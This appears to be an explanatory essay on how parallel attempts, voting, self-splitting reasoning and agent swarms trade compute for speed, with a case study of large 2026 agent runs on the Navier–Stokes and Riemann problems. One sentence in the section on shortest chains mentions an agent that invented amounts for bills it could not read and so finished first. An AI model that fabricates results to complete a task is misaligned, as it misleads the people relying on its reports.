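When no test can verify a result, the operator can have another model score all the results and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-*n*. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares a reward model, a model trained to rate answers, with a hypothetical checker that never makes a mistake. Best-of-*n* works for essays, designs and calculations, but the operator has to wait for every attempt to finish, and the scoring model may give the highest score to a wrong answer that looks convincing.

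The loss from poor selection can be large. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured how often a model wrote at least one correct program for a problem, and how often using the visible tests to choose among its programs yielded a correct one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the second rate was 12.5 percentage points lower than the first when the model did not reason before writing, and 3.4 points lower when it did.

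A third method, majority voting, is to take the most common answer. It needs no checker, but the answers must be easy to compare, like numbers or multiple-choice options. If there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, three independent attempts produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 35.2%, which is worse than a single attempt. When there are many possible wrong answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as the errors are spread across different answers.

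When the answer is a quantity, attempts can be combined by taking their median instead of a vote. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a test that compared the median of 30 estimates from the same model with a single estimate. The median was much better for weak models but no better for the strongest.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula for *P* assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the task. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and this greatly reduces the gain. Suppose again that the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones:

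(0.999 + 0.271) / 2 = 63.5%

A single attempt still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but three attempts raise the success rate to only 63.5% instead of 87.5%. Half of the extra compute goes to easy tasks that one attempt would probably have solved.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how large this effect can be. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of 167 programming problems with one attempt. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of eight would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. With eight attempts, the model solved 77.8%, even though Gu and colleagues chose among the attempts using the hidden tests that define a correct solution. All eight attempts failed on the other 37 problems.

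For votes, there is a formula for how much shared errors matter. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, *n* attempts are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. A thousand attempts with the same correlation would count as 3.3.

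*Model Capability Dominates* tried to make the attempts more varied by giving each its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but concluded that this doesn't work. Gwern suggests training models to produce more varied attempts, since redundancy is what limits best-of-*n*.

Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one. The vote probably did worse partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*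 (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

### Not waiting for the slowest attempt

A vote normally requires every attempt to finish, and reasoning chains vary a lot in length. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) tracked the majority answer as the chains grew and found that, on average, it stopped changing when the longest chain had reached 31% of its final length. An operator who could recognise that point could stop all the chains there and deliver the same answer about three times sooner. But the point is hard to recognise, because a majority that looks settled can still change.

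An even simpler method, which needs no checker, is to take the answer from whichever chain finishes first; the operator can then stop the others. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains that the same model wrote for the same question. The shortest chain was 25% to 50% shorter than a random one, and on mathematics problems it was right more often, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the model. The longest chains had up to 75% more tokens than random ones and were right less often, by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests. Taking the first answer therefore saved time and improved accuracy in these tests.

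This fits Wang's puzzle data, where failed chains were longer than successful ones. The pattern may not hold for agents, whose running times also depend on tools. An agent that skips the hard part of a task, like the one that invented amounts for bills it couldn't read, would finish first.

### Many short chains or one long one

The operator could also use the compute for several short chains on one long chain, but the long chain would take more time. At 60 tokens per second, six parallel chains of 4,096 tokens each take 68 seconds, while one chain with the same total takes 410 seconds. The short chains are the better choice for speed if they are accurate enough, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether they are.

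*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared two ways of using the same number of tokens. In one, a model made three, six or nine independent attempts at a question, and the final answer was chosen by vote. In the other, the model saw its earlier attempts each time and tried to improve on them. Across five freely downloadable models, two mathematics exams and a set of graduate-level science questions, improving earlier attempts gave better results in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest difference was for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, where six attempts in sequence scored 76.7% and six in parallel scored 30.0%.

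The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains part of this difference. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a much smaller reasoning model wrote an average of 24,600 tokens per problem on the same exam. An independent attempt has to stop when it runs out of tokens, but a model that sees its earlier work can continue from it.

Gu and colleagues, who didn't limit the length of reasoning, got the opposite result. When both methods produced the same number of answers, parallel attempts did better than sequential ones on both mathematics and programming. Models that saw their earlier answers did little to find new ones. By the eighth round, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens on average when it could see all its previous solutions. On one mathematics problem, a smaller model gave the same wrong answer in two successive rounds, with almost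 the same text. The comparison favours parallel attempts, however, because the short later rounds meant that the sequential method used fewer tokens.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* compared eight attempts without reasoning to one attempt with reasoning on three sets of programming problems, measuring time as well as accuracy.

| Problems | Accuracy of eight short attempts, compared with one reasoning attempt | Time taken by eight short attempts |
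|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Within 0.2 points | About 2.3 times less |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.3 points higher | About the same |
| HumanEval+ | 1.3 points lower | 1.64 times more |

The accuracy differences on these problems are small, so it makes sense to choose the faster method. The choice can matter much more on harder problems. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and assumed a perfect checker. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning chain by default, answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions correctly at least once in five attempts, while the best reasoning model got 77.7% right with one attempt. On logic puzzles with many conditions to satisfy at once, GPT-4o reached only 35.1% with five attempts, and the best reasoning model solved 96.1% with one.

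*Let Me Think!* (2025) states in its subtitle that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. A combination lock with ten dials shows how such a difference can arise. If each dial clicks at the right digit, one person can open the lock by working on one dial at a time, in at most 100 tries. People who each guess all ten digits at once would need about ten billion guesses between them. The first method takes far fewer tries because each step builds on the digits already found.

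### Parallel thinking modes

AI companies sell settings that have several chains or agents work on a question at once. Google offered one of the first, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in 2025 to subscribers paying $250 a month. It was Google's first publicly available system of this kind, according to OODA Loop's *Google Rolls Out Gemini Deep Think AI*. The extra compute improved the answers, but TechTarget puts the response time at minutes, compared with seconds for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

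Google used a version of Deep Think at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and later gave it to a group of mathematicians, saying that the model "takes hours to reason". This suggests that the model needed much of the 4.5-hour limit to win its gold medal, so it may not have been much faster than the students.

Later versions scored much higher. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reported 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, when the model could run programs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in ordinary reasoning mode. Google had also updated the underlying model, so the difference doesn't show how much the parallel reasoning contributed.

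Meta makes a stronger claim about speed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), saying that the model's Contemplating mode performs better than a single agent that thinks for longer, with "comparable latency". This mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Life After Llama* explains that it uses several agents to propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta gives no response times, so nobody can calculate a speed ratio from its figures.

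### Models that split their own reasoning

Independent attempts repeat a lot of work because each one starts from the beginning. Researchers have therefore trained models to split a single reasoning chain wherever its parts don't depend on each other.

Lian and colleagues' model, ThreadWeaver, first writes a short list of subtasks. The operator's software then starts one stream per subtask, and no stream has access to the others. When all the streams have finished, the model reads the results and continues in a single stream. To train it, Lian and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 959 ordinary reasoning chains in this form. They then trained the model on problems, rewarding correct answers and giving a small bonus if the work ran in parallel.

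ThreadWeaver scored 71.9% over six sets of mathematics problems, while an ordinary reasoning model trained from the same 8-billion-weight base on the same problems scored 72.2%. ThreadWeaver's longest path, which counts only the longest stream wherever several run side by side, was 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for the ordinary model. The speedup varied by problem set, averaging 1.53 times on a set of university-level science and mathematics questions but only 1.03 times on the AIME 2025.

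Lian and colleagues also timed 50 problems:

162.3 seconds on one chip / 142.2 seconds on four chips = 1.14

Four chips therefore saved 20 seconds per problem, while tying up 3.5 times as much chip time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, argue that splitting work into subtasks misses most of the reasoning steps that a model could run at the same time. They sorted these steps into subtasks, which the answer needs, and trials, which are alternative ideas that may or may not work. For example, a model that has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10 could try many combinations at once, instead of one after another until it finds 9 × 10 / 6 + 9. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up 65.5% of the steps that DeepSeek-V4 could have run at the same time.

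Zhang and colleagues trained a model to run both subtasks and trials in parallel, and timed it on the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

| Problems | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 easy | 304 seconds | 188 seconds | 1.6 |
| 11 medium | 465 seconds | 336 seconds | 1.4 |
| 6 hard | 716 seconds | 487 seconds | 1.5 |

The gain over an ordinary reasoning model may be much smaller. Parason generated an average of 32,800 tokens per problem on this exam, of which 19,000 were on the longest path. Zhang and colleagues divide the first number by the second to get a 1.7-fold speedup. But the ordinary model that Lian and colleagues trained used only 19,400 tokens per problem on the same exam. It scored 78.3%, while Parason's versions scored between 73.5% and 78.2%. Much of Parason's parallel work was therefore work that the ordinary model didn't do.

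Parallel attempts seem more useful when time is short. When Zhang and colleagues limited the longest path to 8,192 tokens, a little over two minutes at 60 tokens per second, the best version scored 60.3% on the exam. A version that had learned the parallel format from examples but had not received the later training for speed and accuracy scored 41.8%.

An agent can also reason in parallel while it waits for a tool. *Second Thought* (2026) uses this time for extra lines of thought, which the agent adds to its main chain when the result arrives. Gwern suggests doing the same while waiting for a user, by working out plans for the most likely replies. If the user sends one of those replies, the agent can answer almost immediately.

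### How far parallel work can go

Two quantities limit how fast any number of workers can finish a job. One is the work, *W*, which is the total number of steps. The other is *D*, the number of those steps on the critical path, which have to happen one after another. With *m* workers, the job takes at least *D* steps of time, and also at least *W*/*m*. Brent's bound, named after the mathematician Richard Brent, gives an upper limit on the time *T*:

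$$T \le D + \frac{W - D}{m}$$

It assumes that all steps take equally long, that no worker stays idle while a step is ready, and that passing on results takes no time.

Suppose that only 10 of the 40 steps in the running example lie on the critical path. One agent needs 20 minutes, at 30 seconds per step. With four agents, the bound is

10 + 30/4 = 17.5 steps, or 8.75 minutes

With 30 agents, the bound is 11 steps, or 5.5 minutes. Even an unlimited number of agents would need 10 steps, or 5 minutes. Like Amdahl's law, the bound shows why each additional agent saves less time. If all 40 steps were on the critical path, a second agent would save no time.

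A cleverer method may have a shorter critical path. But Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that for some problems no efficient method has a short one. They compare this to Sudoku, where a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others.

Their formal definition uses circuits, in which signals pass through layers of simple switches. A problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it and the number of layers grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. When the input grows from a thousand to a million items, the logarithm doubles from about 10 to 20, while a method that handles the items one by one needs a thousand times as many steps. A problem is inherently serial if a computer can solve it in a reasonable number of steps but it isn't parallel in this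 sense.

One example is Rule 110, which produces rows of black and white cells. Eight simple rules determine each cell from three cells in the row above. There is probably no general way to compute a distant row without working through the rows in between. Liu and colleagues expect the same of simulating many colliding objects, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

The theory also explains why long reasoning chains are useful. A model can do only a limited number of consecutive operations in one pass through its layers, and each token in a reasoning chain adds another pass. Many short chains run in parallel provide as much computation as one long chain, but fewer consecutive steps.

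These results have limited implications for practical tasks. They rest on the widely believed but unproven assumption that inherently serial problems exist. They also concern the hardest cases of a problem as it grows, so most cases in practice may still be easy to divide. An approximate answer may be enough, and computing it may have a much shorter critical path. In tests, ThreadWeaver solved some problems three times faster but others from the same set no faster, so the type of task alone doesn't determine how much of it can run in parallel.

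A person also has to work through a long critical path, so it doesn't make an AI slower than a person. If the expert in the running example needed the same 40 steps, each step would take the expert three minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the agent. The agent would be six times as fast even if no two steps could run at once.

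## Many agents working together on one problem

Unlike agents that work independently, agents that work together can divide the task, share what they find, and drop an approach once one of them has shown that it fails. A group can therefore finish sooner than its fastest member would alone. But the agents also spend time writing messages, waiting for each other, and merging results, and they may still duplicate work.

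### How a swarm divides a task

Developers call a group of agents working together on one problem a swarm. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a main agent splits the task, creates subagents as it needs them, and combines their results. Each subagent keeps a separate history of its search and sends back only a short report, so the main agent's history grows more slowly.

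Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measure the critical path of a swarm in steps:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{main}} + \sum_{g} \max_i N_{g,i}$$

*N*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the main agent takes, and *N*<sub>*g,i*</sub> is the number that subagent *i* takes in round *g* of delegation. Only the longest subagent run in each round counts toward the critical path, because the main agent has to wait for it. Wu and colleagues define the idealized speedup as the total number of steps divided by the critical path.

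Suppose the main agent in the running example keeps 10 of the 40 steps and gives 10 to each of three subagents:

10 + 10 = 20 steps, or 10 minutes

The swarm takes half as long as a single agent when the subagents split the work equally. If one subagent gets 20 steps and the others get 5 each, the critical path is 30 steps, or 15 minutes. The main agent also has to write instructions and merge the reports. If that takes four extra steps, even the equal split needs 24 steps, or 12 minutes.

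A swarm can have a high idealized speedup without saving time. If two subagents run the same search, both searches count towards the total, although the second contributes nothing.

### Measured speedups

Wu and colleagues tested swarms on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The last row shows Ling-3-Flash after they trained it to work as both main agent and subagent.

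| Model | Correct, single agent | Correct, swarm | Idealized speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | 1.44 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1.69 |
| Ling-3-Flash, trained | 66.5% | 73.5% | 1.71 |

Most of the swarms answered more questions correctly, but even the best did only 1.71 steps of work for each step on the critical path. These figures don't account for how long each step takes, so the actual time saved could be smaller or larger.

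Bad reports are one source of wasted work. Wu and colleagues first rewarded all subagents whenever the team got the right answer. An AI judge rated 13.8% of the resulting reports as harmful, meaning they could push the search towards a wrong answer. When training also accounted for the quality of each report, the harmful share fell to 9.9% and the critical path shrank from 323 to 244 steps, although the training never rewarded speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports reduced the need for corrective searches, but they did not measure this.

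Moonshot reports larger gains for its Kimi models. According to Kimi's website, the swarm mode of Kimi K2.5 cut total running time by 80% in internal tests, a fivefold speedup. On broad web searches, it needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a speedup of up to 4.5 times for the newer K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps while the main agent takes 15. If 300 subagents shared 4,000 steps equally in a single round, each would take about 13:

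4,000 / (15 + 13) ≈ 140

The reported speedup is far below this, probably because few tasks split so evenly and a single agent wouldn't need all 4,000 steps. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* warns that swarm tasks use much more of a subscriber's quota than ordinary agent tasks.

Moonshot trained the model on tasks that suit swarms. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), lists searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the main agent earned extra reward for real speedups and for subagents that finished their work, which discouraged it from starting useless subagents. Moonshot phased out both rewards during training until only the result counted. It has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

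Running more agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. Gao and colleagues had ten models direct swarms of subagents on eight kinds of tasks, and compared how long the work took with how long it would have taken one piece at a time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents, but its average score was 38.6, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to unnecessary waiting and repeated work. The models were worst at merging the subagents' results.

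A swarm of agents can do worse than a single agent given the same time. *SoL-Pi* (2026) gave three set-ups two hours to make a program run in as few simulated processor cycles as possible.

| Set-up | Cycles (fewer is better) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,333 | $39 |
| Coordinator with 20 workers | 1,366 | $82 |
| Coordinator with 20 workers using a more efficient agent program | 1,127 | $60 |

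The first swarm cost twice as much as the single agent and produced a slightly slower program. The second swarm beat both. But each set-up ran only once, and the workers used a different model from the single agent, so the number of agents may not explain the results.

Sharing results seems most useful when one agent can build on another's discovery. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents used a shared board to post their findings as they looked for theoretical materials in which an unusual electronic state would be more stable. In all six test campaigns, the swarm overtook the better of two isolated agents within hours. One swarm of five reached its final design in five steps by four different agents. One agent varied one group of parameters, another added a second group, and others refined both together. The swarms had more agents than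 the isolated pairs, so part of their lead may come from extra compute.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can break down in this way if a suitable smooth force acts on it.

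OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run that began after researchers at the company heard a rumour, on September 1, 2026, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, and on some easier problems, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

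The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that these flows can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, its staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new instructions for the others. The group that solved the problem had received such instructions and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it, for a total of 105 hours.

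The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. With 10,000 agents, that is 270 messages each, or one about every 20 minutes:

130 billion / 2.7 million ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

The agents therefore did a lot of work between messages. If every agent had received all of them, each would have had to read 8.5 messages per second for the whole run.

### From 88 hours to 100 years

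The same totals give the average output of an agent:

130 billion / 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

13 million / 316,800 seconds = 41 tokens per second

This is slightly below the standard output speed of GPT-6 Astra, and it includes any time the agents spent reading or waiting for tools. The number of agent-hours, each of which is one agent running for one hour, is

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years

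A single agent working at the same average speed would need a century to do the same amount of work. Even if it wrote 750 tokens per second without a break, like OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 5.5 years. The Euler result took far less:

100 × 50 = 5,000 agent-hours, or about 7 months

These figures assume a constant number of agents, but OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, about 38 hours remained after that result. If all 10,000 agents had worked only during those hours, the total would be 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years, and each agent would have averaged 95 tokens per second. The token total doesn't depend on how many agents ran at any time, so neither does the 5.5-year figure.

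The 100-year figure also assumes that the proof required all the work, which it probably didn't, since some groups were trying to prove the opposite. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) breaks down the work in a smaller run, in which Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found an important result on a related question. Two subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to them, 13 checked the arguments and 2 helped write the paper. The other 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. A single agent could have skipped those 30 jobs if it had known in advance which ideas would work, but nobody knew.

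The critical path, the chain of steps that led to the Navier–Stokes proof, can't have taken longer than the run's 88 hours, so neither the 100 years nor the 5.5 years is its length. It may have been much shorter than 88 hours. For example, if the decisive idea came late in the run but didn't depend on the earlier work, a luckier group might have finished within a day. To find the critical path, one would need to know which results each step of the proof used and when the agents found them.

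### What is the fair human comparison?

Mathematicians had known of the problem for about 90 years, since Jean Leray's work in 1934. That span doesn't measure how long the problem takes humans, because nobody worked on it full-time throughout, and most of those who did work on it were not trying to prove what turned out to be true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes the mathematician Diego Córdoba saying that ten years ago, nobody believed the equations could break down in this way.

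OpenAI's agents also started from what people had already found. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method that combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023, they had used it to prove a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, but the proof required an outside force that was not smooth enough for the Millennium problem. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had suggested with Fan Zheng. The agents' 88 hours therefore cover the last part of a much longer project.

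The closest human comparison is the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who spent almost a year working on the same method with several AI models. Progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine reports that they had verified the proof in Lean by August 22. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

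The table compares three possible human times with the 105 hours that OpenAI's run took, counting 2,000 working hours per year for one person.

| Starting point | Full-time hours for one person | Divided by 105 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leray's work in 1934 | 180,000 | 1,700 |
| The Euler result of 2023 | 6,000 | 57 |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's project | Up to 2,000 | Up to 19 |

None of these is a true speed ratio, because no person completed the same task. The first includes nine decades when the necessary methods didn't exist. The second has the right starting point, but it isn't clear how much time anyone spent on the remaining gap. The third measures people who had AI help and solved a different problem.

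By a rough estimate, OpenAI's agents did not need less total labour than Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI's Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours. If the two mathematicians had both worked full-time for a year, they would have spent about 4,000 hours, not counting the work of their AI models. The agents finished within 50 hours because nearly 100 of them worked at the same time, around the clock. However, the two sides proved different versions of the result, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said their methods were totally different.

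The rumour also gave OpenAI a hint that the mathematicians lacked. It was wrong about what Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved, but it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars trying to find it first. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's model benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with the company's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the work helped improve its models.

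### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. They got there by a different route from OpenAI's, with a specialist guiding the AI over several weeks. The timeline that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarizes begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. That is 41 days:

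41 × 24 / 88 = 11

The proof took about 11 times as long as the Navier–Stokes run. Without the number of agents or tokens, we can't tell whether it took longer because the problem had a longer critical path or because fewer agents worked on it. The starting date is also somewhat arbitrary, since Claude's failed attempt with 60 subagents had happened by August, and Alpöge had been working with Claude for months.

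There is no human completion time for this problem either. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft of a different proof appeared online, but within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the code the next day. The task was complete by then if it was only to establish that the hypothesis is true, but if it includes an explanation that mathematicians can follow, it may take years more, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects.

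### Could money or more people do the same?

At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost

130,000 × $50 = $6.5 million

or about $7.40 per agent-hour. This leaves out the cost of input, and OpenAI's own costs for the unreleased model may be quite different. It is consistent with Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars, which Quanta Magazine reports, and with the "millions of dollars" in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated $15 million for all the problems OpenAI tried, which together used 300 billion tokens. More than half of the tokens therefore went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the only other solution OpenAI announced from the run was the one for the Euler equations.

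A large company can pay this for a famous problem, but few ordinary tasks are worth $74,000 per hour of running time. Many open problems need much less. Claude's result on the Riemann zeta function took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at Astra's price. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. Cost therefore mainly limits work on the hardest problems, where the agents have to explore many approaches that fail.

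Could people match such a run by adding staff? Suppose that an expert needs six times as long as an agent for each piece of work, as in the running example:

880,000 × 6 = 5.28 million hours, or 2,640 years of full-time work

At $50 an hour, that would cost $264 million, about 40 times as much as the agents. Experts would need fewer hours if their judgement let them skip many of the dead ends. But few mathematicians knew the relevant method, and a new recruit would need time to learn it, whereas OpenAI could start another copy of its model with the same knowledge.

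Extra staff also can't shorten the critical path. If it took the agents the full 88 hours, experts who were six times slower would need 528 hours, or about 13 weeks at 40 hours a week, however many people worked on the rest. If it took the agents only 10 hours, the experts could in principle finish it in a week and a half, provided that thousands of them were already organized to explore everything else at the same time.
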